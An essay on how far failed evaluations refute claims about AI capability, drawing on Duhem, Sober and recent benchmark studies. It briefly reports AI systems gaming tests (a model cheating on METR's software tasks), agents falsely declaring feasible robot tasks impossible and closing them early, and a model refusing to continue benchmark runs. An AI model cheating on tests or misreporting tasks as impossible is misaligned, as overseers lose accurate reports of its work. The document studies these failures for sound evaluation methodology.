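# When a negative result can refute a claim about what an AI system can do

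## Capability claims, negative results and the logic that connects them

Developers, governments and independent researchers test what AI systems can do by giving them a batch of tasks, such as faulty programs to repair, and counting how many they complete. Failures are usually harder to interpret than successes, because a system can fail a task it is able to do if the instructions are confusing, a tool crashes or the program that marks the answers contains a mistake. People nevertheless base important decisions on failures. A company may cite a model's failures at a dangerous task as grounds for releasing it, and a laboratory may abandon a research direction after a few months without success.

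A *capability claim* is a statement that a named AI system can do a named kind of task, under stated conditions and to a stated standard. "This model is good at programming" is not a capability claim because it leaves out which programming tasks are meant, what tools and how much time the model gets, and how often it has to succeed. A *negative result* is a study outcome in which the system did not show the capability being tested, whatever the reason.

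Nobody observes a capability directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) classes most of the capabilities that researchers want to test as theoretical properties, which they must infer from performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what capability is. Their objection applies to low scores as well as high ones.

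A fully specified capability claim might be that system S, given standard tools and eight hours per task, completes at least 30% of the tasks in family F. To test this claim, researchers draw 20 tasks from F independently and at random and run S on them. S completes none. Most people would probably reject the claim, and they may well be right, but rejecting it requires more assumptions than it seems to.

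### The simple refutation

The quick argument runs like this:

1. If S can do the tasks, S will pass the test.
2. S did not pass the test.
3. Therefore S cannot do the tasks.

Logicians call this form *modus tollens*. It is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (Widaman, 2023) gives this example: if it is raining, there are clouds; there are no clouds; so it is not raining.

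Premise 1 is false as it stands. A capable system passes only if the instructions reach it intact, the tools work, it gets the full eight hours, and the grader (the program or person scoring the answers) marks a correct solution as correct. Each of these conditions is an *auxiliary assumption*, meaning something besides the capability claim that must be true for the claim to predict success in the test.

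Widaman sets out a fuller version of the argument, which the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1990. Write T for the theory under test, A₁ for auxiliary theories, A₂ for assumptions about the measuring instruments, C₁ for the conditions of the study, C₂ for "all other things being equal", and D for the predicted data. Then:

- If T and A₁ and A₂ and C₁ and C₂, then D.
- Not D.
- Therefore not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, or not C₁, or not C₂.

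For S, T is the capability claim, A₂ includes the working grader, and C₁ includes the tools and the eight hours. A failed prediction strictly implies only that at least one item on the list is false.

Graders do turn out to be the false item. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, and OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, 59.4% of those problems had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. Anyone who had read those particular failures as limits of the model would often have been reading the limits of the tests. (The auditors picked problems that the model kept failing, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But those are exactly the problems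 on which a negative result would rest.)

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem worked out this difficulty for physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. In one of his cases, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray of light is parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced from this that a suitably polarized beam, interfering with its own reflection from a glass plate at 45°, should produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to the glass. He ran the experiment, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

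Duhem then notes that Wiener also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate tracks that brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis if one measured brightness by potential energy instead of kinetic energy. An AI researcher who blames the grader for a string of failures similarly keeps a hypothesis by changing the measure.

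Duhem concluded that a physicist can only test hypotheses as a group. When the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". A physicist who blames one hypothesis is assuming that the others are true, so the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

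AI researchers can often test their auxiliary assumptions separately, because many of those assumptions concern pieces of software. They can give the grader a solution already known to be correct, or read the logs to see whether a tool crashed. Duhem's problem remains, but it is much more tractable than it was in nineteenth-century optics, where the doubtful assumptions were themselves theories of light.

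Some of the ambiguity, though, comes from the task itself. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing in which each question requires a set of separate skills. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. In the strict version of the model, a person needs every skill to answer correctly, so a wrong answer points to a missing skill or a careless slip, but doesn't show which skill is missing. Finding that out requires other questions that test the skills separately.

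A failed test does not by itself show which assumption is false, but that gives no reason to think another assumption will always be available to blame. Joy (1979) draws this distinction in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, which argues that Duhem did not imply, as Adolf Grünbaum and other philosophers thought, that a determined defender can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Someone who saves the claim about S by blaming the grader has asserted that the grader is broken, and other people can check whether it is.

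Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies Duhem's problem (usually called the Duhem–Quine problem) to tests of language models. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, when theory leads us to expect the two to go together. Either the benchmarks measure badly or the theory needs revision. Freiesleben thinks we should often doubt the benchmarks first, because machine learning has only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating them. This is a reasonable judgement about the current state of the field, given the SWE-bench audit, but it would carry little weight against a study whose authors had checked their grader.

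A *refutation* is a negative result that, once its background assumptions have been checked, gives sufficient reason under a stated rule to reject the capability claim, so a failed prediction alone is not enough.

### Why a tiny probability is not enough

Even if the researchers confirm that the grader, the tools and the clock all worked, the claim that S completes at least 30% of the tasks is still logically compatible with twenty failures in a row. It only makes them improbable. If the claim is true, the chance that S fails a randomly drawn task is at most 0.7, and the chance that it fails all 20 is at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

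Even if a claim makes a result very improbable and the result happens, it doesn't follow that the claim is very probably false, as the philosopher Elliott Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*. If you draw one card from a normal, shuffled deck, the chance of the seven of hearts is 1/52, but drawing it gives you no reason to think that the deck was abnormal. The same holds when the odds are much longer. A correct theory of a roulette wheel puts the chance of double zero at 1/38 on each spin. If you spin the wheel 3,800 times and get 100 double zeros, the theory gives that exact sequence a probability of (1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰, which is extremely small. Yet 100 double zeros is the number the theory would lead you to expect.

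A result that is improbable under a hypothesis need not lower your confidence in that hypothesis. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a servant brings you one of two urns. In the first urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001% are. You draw a white ball. This was improbable if the servant brought the first urn, but 20,000 times less probable if he brought the second, so it is evidence for the first. Sober concludes that such evidence is comparative, meaning that an observation favours one hypothesis over another. He makes an exception for a hypothesis that strictly entails an observation, because a failed prediction then rules the hypothesis out.

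So the figure of 0.0008 has to be compared with the chance of the same result under a rival claim. If S completes 1% of the tasks in F, the chance of 20 straight failures is 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, and the result favours this rival over the 30% claim by a factor of about a thousand. If S completes 25% of them, the chance is also tiny, about 0.003, and the result separates 25% from 30% only weakly.

A third rival hypothesis is that S is perfectly capable but the grader rejects every answer. Twenty failures would then be certain, so they fit a broken grader at least as well as they fit an incapable system, and another two hundred failures would not help tell them apart. Calculation cannot replace checking the auxiliary assumptions. Smaller faults cause a similar problem. Jo and Wilson point out that the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context shift the model's performance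 systematically, so these errors do not average out like random noise. One bad prompt used throughout can make all 20 runs fail.

Widaman disputes the claim that modus tollens fails when its premises are probabilistic. The standard counterexample is this: if a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; so this person is probably not American. Widaman agrees that the conclusion is nonsense but blames the way the argument's inventors set it up. He argues that the first premise should stay categorical and that the uncertainty belongs in the second, in the judgement of whether the predicted outcome occurred.

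We can restate the case of S by saying that if the claim is true, S's success rate over the whole of F is certainly at least 30%, and the uncertainty is whether 20 failures show the rate to be lower. This is a good way to lay out the argument, but someone must still decide how strong the evidence has to be, and the claim must still be compared with a rival hypothesis. The Congress example goes wrong because the rival hypothesis makes the evidence even less likely, since few Americans are members of Congress but no non-Americans are.

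### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which people often use to defend untested or barely tested claims, is wrong if taken literally. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay from an online forum, explains why. Your present confidence in a hypothesis is a weighted average of the confidence you would have after seeing a piece of evidence and the confidence you would have after looking for it and not seeing it. If seeing it would raise your confidence, not seeing it must lower your confidence at least slightly. The size of the drop depends on how likely you would be to see the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

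If a system is equally likely to have or lack some capability, and a capable system would pass a test 95% of the time while an incapable one never would, a failure should lower confidence in the capability from 50% to about 5%. If the test is instead so hard, or so badly designed, that a capable system would pass it only 5% of the time, a failure should lower confidence only to about 49%. The forum essay draws the same contrast when it discusses gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never existed.

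In the educational models that Jo and Wilson describe, the *slip* probability is the chance that someone with all the required skills still gets the answer wrong, and the *guess* probability is the chance that someone without them gets it right. A failure is informative when slips are rare. Much of the work in testing an AI system is making slips rare, or at least finding out how common they are.

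### Refuted, undecided or invalid

A negative result therefore admits of three readings, and it helps to keep them apart.

A negative result may refute the claim, leave it undecided, or come from an invalid run. The result is undecided if the study ran as intended but cannot distinguish the claim from its rivals. Had the researchers drawn three tasks from F instead of 20, a system that just met the 30% standard would have failed all of them about a third of the time (0.7³ is 0.343), so three failures would be weak evidence against the claim. The run is invalid if something broke and the claim was never tested. If the tools were offline all day, for example, the failures are not evidence about what S can do with working tools. Researchers can follow up an undecided result with more or better tasks, but they need to repair an invalid study, and adding tasks to it would waste money.

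Medical researchers have built a similar scheme for "digital twins", computer models of individual patients that predict how they would fare under a different treatment. In *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026) propose giving any claim drawn from such a model a verdict of Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. A claim that fails one mandatory check gets a Fail, however well the model does elsewhere. If no check fails but one remains unresolved, the verdict is Indeterminate, and the assessors record the reason. The reason matters because Indeterminate can cover both undecided and invalid studies.

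How often "undecided" is the right verdict depends on the kind of claim. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a language model explaining its own answer uses what actually caused that answer. The experiments added a sentence to each question saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then altered the models' internal activity to see whether their explanations depended on the added sentence, and in those three models no apparent effect survived its control. The paper's verdict is only "not established", because the influence could have travelled by a route the experiments did not test. This caution suits a claim that *some* route exists (Karl Popper made a similar point about existence statements). The claim about S is easier to refute because it specifies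 a success rate over a defined family of tasks.

Whether a run is counted as failed or invalid can change a result greatly. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports three estimates from the same runs. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its standard rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

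Whether the 20 failures of S refute the claim depends on four conditions, which the literature mostly discusses separately. The *target* is the exact claim that the study tests (system, task family, conditions, success criterion and required success rate). Farzi and colleagues would have researchers register it beforehand, since a run cut off after two hours does not test a claim about eight. The *counterfactual* is what the study would have shown if the claim's truth value had been different. Sober's argument implies that 20 failures are no evidence against the claim if a capable S would have produced them too. *Support* means that the study includes cases where S could change the outcome by exercising the capability, much as Farzi and colleagues require patient data to include the treatments that a claim compares. The *decision rule* sorts possible results into "claim refuted", "claim upheld"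 and "undecided". Researchers have to fix it in advance, as Eftekharizadeh did, because anyone who has already seen 20 failures can easily invent a rule that 20 failures satisfy.

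## Why an operational failure can end a line of work without refuting the capability

An *operational failure* is a study or project that fails because of problems in its execution (bugs, missing tools, cost, time) and so never tests the capability claim as intended. It can be a good reason to stop work. But people who stop are tempted to conclude that the system can't do the task, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

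Whether to spend more on a project depends on what another attempt would cost, what else the money could buy, and how much the team would probably learn from it. A team can therefore stop a project without having evidence that the capability claim is false.

Suppose a small software firm wants to know whether an AI model can translate its old billing programs into a modern language. Its engineers put the chance at 40%. If the model can do it, the firm saves $60,000, and a trial that would settle the question costs $10,000. On average the trial is worth 0.4 × $60,000 − $10,000 = $14,000, so the firm starts. On the first day the engineers discover that the old programs only run on a kind of machine the firm no longer owns, and that a replacement would raise the cost of the trial to $30,000. They still put the chance that the model can do the translation at 40%, but carrying on is now worth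 0.4 × $60,000 − $30,000 = −$6,000, so the firm should stop.

The setback has hardly changed the chance that the model can translate the programs. Perhaps the engineers treat it as slight evidence against the model, because programs that need an obsolete machine may also be harder to translate. If the setback was 5% more likely with a model that can't do the job than with one that can, the chance falls from 40% to about 39%.

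A bank with the same programs, model and failed trial, but with $600,000 at stake, should buy the machine, since 0.4 × $600,000 is $240,000. The firm is right not to buy it, even though it agrees with the bank about the model. If the firm's engineers could instead earn $10,000 on another project in the same weeks, they should abandon the trial as soon as it costs more than $14,000.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories run by robots and AI systems, expresses this comparison as an equation. Under this rule, a laboratory stops experimenting when the best conclusion it could issue now is worth at least as much as the best next experiment, after subtracting that experiment's costs. The hypothesis doesn't have to be false for this condition to be met.

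### Runs that test nothing

System S completed none of the 20 tasks drawn from family F. Suppose 12 of the runs crashed before S received its tools.

The 12 crashes would have happened however good S was, so they are not evidence for or against it. That leaves eight real failures, which are much weaker evidence than 20. A researcher who reports "0 of 20" has counted the crashes as failures of S, and should have reported "0 of 8, and 12 crashed".

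This holds only because S had not yet done anything. If S had written a command that deleted its own tools, the crash would be its own doing and would count. The crashes must also be unrelated to which tasks they hit. If the tool server failed whenever a task came with large files, the eight surviving tasks would not be a random draw from F. Xu and colleagues warn that researchers who drop broken trials may be left with a selected sample, and that researchers who score every broken trial as a low result confuse what they are studying with the reliability of their equipment.

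Some researchers now write down beforehand which runs will count. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs, includes a table of these rules in its pre-registration (a plan fixed before data collection). If the model's provider rejects the request before the agent acts, or the scoring program crashes, the run does not count and the researchers replace it. If the agent uses up its 48 permitted actions without succeeding, the run counts as a failure.

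*AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, reports that 36 of 1,345 trials stopped before grading, and it scores none of them. In 34 of these, the software around the model was at fault. The other two stopped because the model, Claude Opus 5, refused to continue. I would treat those two separately because the model caused them, and whether they should count depends on the claim being tested.

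A log printed in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which is about AI-run chemistry laboratories, shows both an operational failure and negative results on one page. Measurement 27 failed before analysis, so the control script paused the campaign and submitted no result for it. Three earlier runs had measured a yield of 0.00%, but they were still informative, and the log lists all three as valid results.

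### Tasks that an AI system wrongly declared impossible

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, studied an AI system that mistakenly treats its failed attempts as proof that something can't be done. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, to write programs for a simulated robot arm. One copy, the coordinator, hands out tasks such as opening a drawer. Another, the worker, writes a program, runs it and revises it when it fails. Lessons go into a shared library for later workers to read. One pass through all the tasks is called a campaign.

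The researchers read the final report on every attempt that ended below 80% success on held-out trials, which used starting positions the worker had not practised on. They counted a claim of impossibility when the report included a statement that a required step could not be done. Failures attributed to the budget, bad luck or a program bug did not count. They called a claim false if any configuration they reported reached 80% on the same task. Under the existing protocol, ASPIRE, an average of 21 of the 60 audited tasks per campaign had a claim of impossibility, and the claim was false for an average of 19.5 of those 21.

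Sun and colleagues also list eleven of these conclusions individually. Ten come from the first ASPIRE campaign and meet three criteria: the conclusion closed a task without a held-out measurement, it asserted that a required step could not be performed, and some campaign solved the task. (They added the eleventh from the second campaign because it illustrates a point.) On every listed task, at least one campaign reached a success rate between 90% and 100%. Four of them show the range of causes:

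| Task | Recorded conclusion | What had gone wrong | Best campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the top drawer and put a bowl in it | The drawer hits a mechanical stop after 1.9 cm | The gripper had closed without reaching the handle | 94% |
| Open the same drawer and put cream cheese in it | The same | The coordinator copied the conclusion and had no failure to base it on | 94% |
| Put the plate on the stove | The bowl is wider than the gripper's jaw | The instruction was about the plate, and the coordinator measured the bowl | 96% |
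| Take a bowl out of the top drawer | The rim is too wide to grasp | The hand had stopped short and closed on air | 90% |

Several of these conclusions rest on a correct measurement. The drawer did move 1.9 cm, but concluding that it could not open required the auxiliary assumption that the gripper was holding the handle. Nobody had checked that assumption, and the control software reported only that the gripper had finished closing.

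These decisions to stop were also poor, since the workers had revisions left. The second ASPIRE campaign solved six of the eleven tasks with the same model and rules, so those six did not need a better method.

The count of false claims is, if anything, too low. The researchers left two conclusions off their list, about pushing a plate to the stove and opening the bottom drawer, because none of their four campaigns solved either task. But in a separate experiment, they gave the same Qwen model a library of strategies and code sketches prepared by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. With that library, Qwen pushed the plate successfully in 90% of trials and opened the drawer in all of them, so both tasks were possible.

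Sun and colleagues give the worker a log of physical measurements after each failure, such as how far the jaws closed and whether anything was between them. Together with a stricter rule about what may enter the library, this cut the false claims from 19.5 tasks per campaign to 8.5. In one campaign with the log, a program for turning off a stove worked from 12 of 15 practice positions, but the log did not include the knob's angle. The worker concluded that the rotation could not be completed, and the coordinator closed the task as blocked. These results come from one model in two simulators, so the rates may not carry over to other systems.

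A similar error appears in AI research done by AI systems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of up to eight days in which 18 models tried to improve the optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's weights) used to train a small language model. According to *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary that draws on the published run records, Grok 4.5 tried a change called row normalization twice and dropped it both times because of a scaling bug it had introduced itself. The commentary describes the idea as sound.

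Prime Intellect's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists Grok 4.5's best validated run at 3,120 training steps and the leading model's at 2,726, where fewer is better. These figures don't show how much the bug affected Grok 4.5's result. Dropping row normalization may have been reasonable each time, given limited hours and many other ideas to try. But the runs provide no evidence about whether it works, because a correct version never ran.

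### Recording the evidence and the decision separately

Reviewers can avoid this confusion by giving the two verdicts separately. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models proposed 415 small experiments, each a cheap test of whether a research direction deserved more money. Fresh copies of two of those models then ran the experiments, and three AI reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each experiment that delivered a result. Under "evidence", the reviewer records whether the run supports the hypothesis, counts against it, does both or does neither, or that they cannot judge. Under "next step", the reviewer chooses a larger study, one more experiment, a repair, a stop, or no decision.

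Kanke's instructions allow a stop on three grounds:

- the run credibly showed that the idea does not work;
- the run credibly showed that something the whole question depends on does not hold;
- the question is settled, and a larger study would add nothing that matters.

An inconclusive run can justify dropping a hypothesis, but not calling it refuted. Suppose an experiment asks why small models show a certain effect, and it turns out that they don't show it. The hypothesis about the cause is still untested, but there is no longer any reason to test it.

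The list doesn't include cost. Reviewers have to go by what the run shows, so they have no label for the billing firm's decision and would probably have to choose "repair" for a trial that nobody should repair. A manager who borrowed the scheme would need a fourth ground for questions that are still open but not worth the cost of answering.

Kanke's results also show that whether an experiment meets its threshold is only a rough guide to what the evidence shows. The model that proposed each experiment set the threshold in advance. Among the sound experiments that missed it, the reviewers found the evidence informative in only half, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. They judged 20% of the sound experiments that met it inconclusive. The reviewers were AI models and, as Kanke acknowledges, there was no human baseline, so the percentages are rough.

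Xu and colleagues label individual trials instead of whole studies. Apart from a code for valid positives, they propose four codes for laboratory experiments, which carry over to a test of S fairly directly:

| Trial code | How a run of S would earn it | What the run informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid negative | S had its tools and eight hours, and a checked grader rejected its answer | The ability of S |
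| Censored | The study measures how long S takes, and S was still working when the clock ran out | The time S needs, which is more than eight hours by an unknown amount |
| Inconclusive | The grader's output is ambiguous | Nothing yet, until someone checks further |
| Execution failure | The tools never arrived | The reliability of the set-up |

Under this scheme, researchers keep every trial on file. The 12 crashed runs don't help in judging S, but they are excellent evidence about the tool server, and the engineer deciding whether to repair it will want them.

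Who labels a run also matters, because anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to report a poor result as a broken run. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports 1,445 trials run by AI systems. The control software assigns each label as it writes the record, so the AI manager cannot revise it afterwards. The software labels a change "discarded" if it ran properly but brought no improvement, and labels a run "failed_invalid" if it broke.

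Mathematicians are used to distinguishing a failed attempt at a proof from a refutation. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that worked on 120 recent conjectures and ended with 10 proofs and 3 refutations. The system keeps one graph for tasks, with their budgets and failures, and another for mathematical claims and the evidence for them. A line of attack can end as "unresolved under the available budget", which changes the task graph but not the status of the conjecture. Running out of budget on the other 107 conjectures does not show that they are false. People do draw that kind of conclusion about AI systems, perhaps because "we couldn't get it to work" sounds so much like "it doesn't work".

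### What to write down when closing a line of work

Researchers who stop a project can withdraw a claim without asserting its opposite. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, followed a project on government funding guidelines in which the researchers had set their stopping rule before the test. When the result was "no-go", they halted the work, withdrew the claim the test was meant to support and went back to revise their protocol. Zhou and Yu apply a similar rule to their own checks. If an attempt to reproduce a document crashes, they record it as invalid, and nobody may later recode it as "no difference found".

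A closure record should preserve that middle position for people who weren't there. For S it might read:

- **Tried:** 20 tasks drawn at random from F, with standard tools and eight hours each.
- **Failed:** The tool server refused the connection in 12 runs, before S had done anything. In eight runs S worked with its tools and the grader rejected its answer.
- **Not tested:** S on the 12 lost tasks, S with any other tools, and S with more than eight hours.
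- **Reason for stopping:** A new server costs more than the answer is worth to us. We regard the claim as undecided.
- **Reopen if:** Another team builds a server that survives 20 dummy runs, or the price of the repair falls by half.

People most often leave out what was not tested, probably because stating it feels like listing things that didn't happen. But stating it keeps later readers from applying the result too broadly. On a related problem, the search for hidden information inside language models, *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) states that a failed detection is evidence about the particular instrument and population tested, and does not automatically show that the information is absent.

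In Sun and colleagues' robot system, one worker failed to grasp a wide plate, and the coordinator wrongly recorded in the shared library that the grasp was infeasible. It added that later tasks with wide rims could stop after a single probe. When the system tried the task again, the new worker read the note and scored 0 out of 50. In a campaign where the system had learned to pinch the rim, it scored 98% on the same task.

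The researchers also tested a rule that admits a lesson to the library only if the program behind it succeeded on at least 8 of 15 practice positions. With this rule alone, the model made nearly as many false claims of impossibility (on 16 tasks, compared with 19.5), but it lost only 8 tasks to them instead of 14. The coordinator reruns weak tasks at the end of each campaign, and many of these reruns now succeeded because the earlier wrong verdicts did not bind them.

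A condition for reopening a line of work has to be something a person can check. "If circumstances change" is useless, because circumstances always change. *The Life of a Negative Result* describes an example from Prime Intellect's runs. Opus 5 tried changing one optimizer setting early on and found no benefit. After the rest of its training recipe had changed, it tested the setting again and got its best result so far. The early result was correct for the early recipe, so an accurate note would have been "no benefit with this recipe, retest if the recipe changes" rather than "this setting doesn't matter."

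### When repeated operational failure is evidence

An obvious objection is that operational failures eventually count as evidence against the capability if team after team runs into them. On this view, one team's failure can be put down to operational problems, but a person who still says "the capability was never properly tested" after many such failures is just protecting a favourite belief.

Repeated failures can be fairly strong evidence that a system lacks a capability, even though each one may have looked operational to the team involved. Suppose five competent teams each try to get a system, S, to do a job. Setting it up is hard, so each team has only a 30% chance of success even if S has the capability. If S lacks it, they all fail. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail with a capable S is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. After five failures, someone who started at even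 odds should put the chance that S is capable at about 14%.

If there is also a 50% chance that all five teams depend on the same broken tool server, five failures only reduce the chance that the system has the capability to about 37%. A thousand failures would reduce it to 33%, the lowest it can go, because another failure through the same server can't show whether the server works. Spending an afternoon examining the server would therefore be more informative than making another thousand attempts.

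So the number of failures matters less than whether one fault could explain them all. Sun and colleagues describe a worker agent whose program had failed from all 15 practice positions, and which then proposed that a top-heavy bottle could not be placed in a basket. A second agent, the verifier, followed the worker's description, failed too, and judged the conclusion sound. The second failure added no evidence that the task was impossible, because the verifier was a copy of the same model trying the same approach and would have failed either way. The other ASPIRE campaign placed the bottle in 88% of trials.

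Failed attempts can share a fault that is not a bug. In the experiment with the library from Claude Opus 5.5, the shared fault was a missing idea. Qwen had started with no successes on seven tasks. The researchers first removed every claim of impossibility from Qwen's own library and told it to try three distinct strategies before giving up. It then succeeded in only 9 of 350 trials, because the workers kept making small variations on their original approach. With the stronger model's library, it succeeded in 342 of 350.

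Failures are stronger evidence against a capability when their causes differ and each team gets past the obstacle that stopped the last one. If one team's software won't install, the next team installs it but runs out of memory, and a third has enough memory but still gets wrong answers, no single fault explains all three failures. The attempts must also get far enough for the system to act. Forty different crashes before S receives its tools would show that the test is very hard to run, but they would not be evidence about what S can do.

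Sun and colleagues also put five other open-weight models through the original protocol on five of the tasks, and none succeeded in any of 5,657 practice episodes. Errors in the models' own programs ended between 41% and 99% of the episodes, depending on the model. The set-up was workable, since an older Qwen model completed 36 of 250 held-out trials in it. I think this is good evidence that the five models cannot work in this protocol, but much weaker evidence that they could not write the same robot programs under another one, because all five results depended on the same protocol. Sun and colleagues say only that the models did not complete the protocol.

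### Failures that refute usefulness

Operational failures can refute a claim about practical usefulness even when they leave the capability claim untouched. Suppose a company sells S with the promise that customers who hand it a task from F will get a finished result at least 80% of the time. This promise covers the tool server as well as the model. If it were true, and crashes struck independently, the chance of 12 or more crashes in 20 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The customer can reject the promise even if S finishes the other eight tasks perfectly. (If a single outage caused all 12 crashes, the customer has seen one bad day and should wait for more evidence.)

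Two runs in *AOS-Bench* ended when Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. The refusals are weak evidence about whether the model can manage the workload, so leaving those runs unscored is defensible in a test of ability. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model to finish the work on time should count them.

In the robot trials, Qwen3.8-27B opened the bottom drawer every time it had a suitable recipe. In the four campaigns where it had to work out a method itself, it never found one. A laboratory that wants a robot to learn new tasks without a stronger model's help therefore has good reason to look elsewhere, but it would be wrong to say that the model cannot open the drawer.

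## The target: which capability claim the study tests

The robot model can open the drawer if it is allowed to follow a recipe, but probably can't if it has to work out a method itself. Researchers therefore have to decide which capability claim they are testing before they ask whether a failure refutes it.

### Four meanings of "can"

Someone who says that S can do the tasks in family F may mean any of four things:

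| Form of claim | The claim about S | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Some way of using S produces a completed task at least once | A search through every way of using S, or a proof that none could work |
| Rate | Under stated conditions, S completes at least 30% of the tasks | Enough failures in a random sample of tasks under those conditions |
| Conditional | S would reliably complete the tasks if it tried | Repeated failure in runs where S did try and nothing interfered |
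| Uplift | People achieve more on these tasks with S than without it | A comparison in which people with S do no better |

The existence claim is almost impossible to refute. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. Any answer has a tiny chance of appearing, so UNIFORM "can" produce a correct solution to any task that has a written answer. People who make existence claims usually have a limit in mind, such as a hundred attempts with ordinary prompts, and stating it makes the claim possible to refute. The claim without a limit still matters for some harmful behaviour. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern.

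Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, are much more willing to declare a capability absent. They hold that a model lacks the capability on a given problem if it never produces a solution despite exhaustive sampling, such as 128 attempts. If all 128 fail, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is about 3/128, or 0.023.

That is a good way to refute a claim about rates, but it doesn't refute an existence claim, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. It would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but in 10,000 attempts it would solve the problem about 24 times. If further training raised its success on each step to 70%, it would solve the problem in about 17% of attempts.

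Claims about a rate are easier to refute, provided they specify what the rate is averaged over. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) average over a range of prompts and questions, and they require the result to stay well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. Under that definition, 20 failures with one prompt test only part of the claim. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, so one failed item doesn't show that the capability is missing.

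The size of the claimed rate matters just as much. If S completes at least 30% of the tasks in F, the probability of 20 straight failures is at most 0.0008. But a system that completes only 5% would fail all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the same failures would not refute a claim of at least 5%. Refuting that claim equally strongly would take about 139 straight failures. S's defenders may lower the claim to 5% after seeing the result, but they have then given up the original claim and made a new one that nobody has tested properly.

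*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates three claims that researchers often conflate: that a model has a capability robustly, that it has it partially, and that it lacks it completely. Twenty failures can be good evidence that the capability isn't robust, but they don't rule out partial capability and are far from enough to establish complete absence.

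Uplift claims are about what people can do with a system's help, so the system's own test results can't settle them. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. S could fail all 20 tasks and still save an engineer a day's work by finding the faulty line, or pass all 20 and be useless to an engineer who already does them faster. Only a trial that compares people with and without S can test an uplift claim.

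### What it means for a model to try

The third form comes from Harding and Sharadin, who adapt it from philosophical work on human abilities. They start from a naive test, in which a researcher gives the model one task and takes success to show ability and failure to show inability. They then show the test's faults with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

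The first fault is that Kevin might guess right about one vase by luck, so the researcher needs to know whether he succeeds reliably over a range of vases.

The second is interference. Kevin might fail because the room is dark or because something has distracted him, but he would still have the ability. For a language model, the equivalents of the lighting include the prompt, the procedure for choosing each next word, and the software that cuts text into fragments. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as background conditions, and count only the architecture and the parameters (the numbers set during training) as the model itself.

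A natural way to repair these two faults is to say that a model has a capability if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers work with this definition, but they reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these vases, or he may be sorting them by wear, which happens to give the right answers. Similarly, suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34. The model can give the correct answer without adding.

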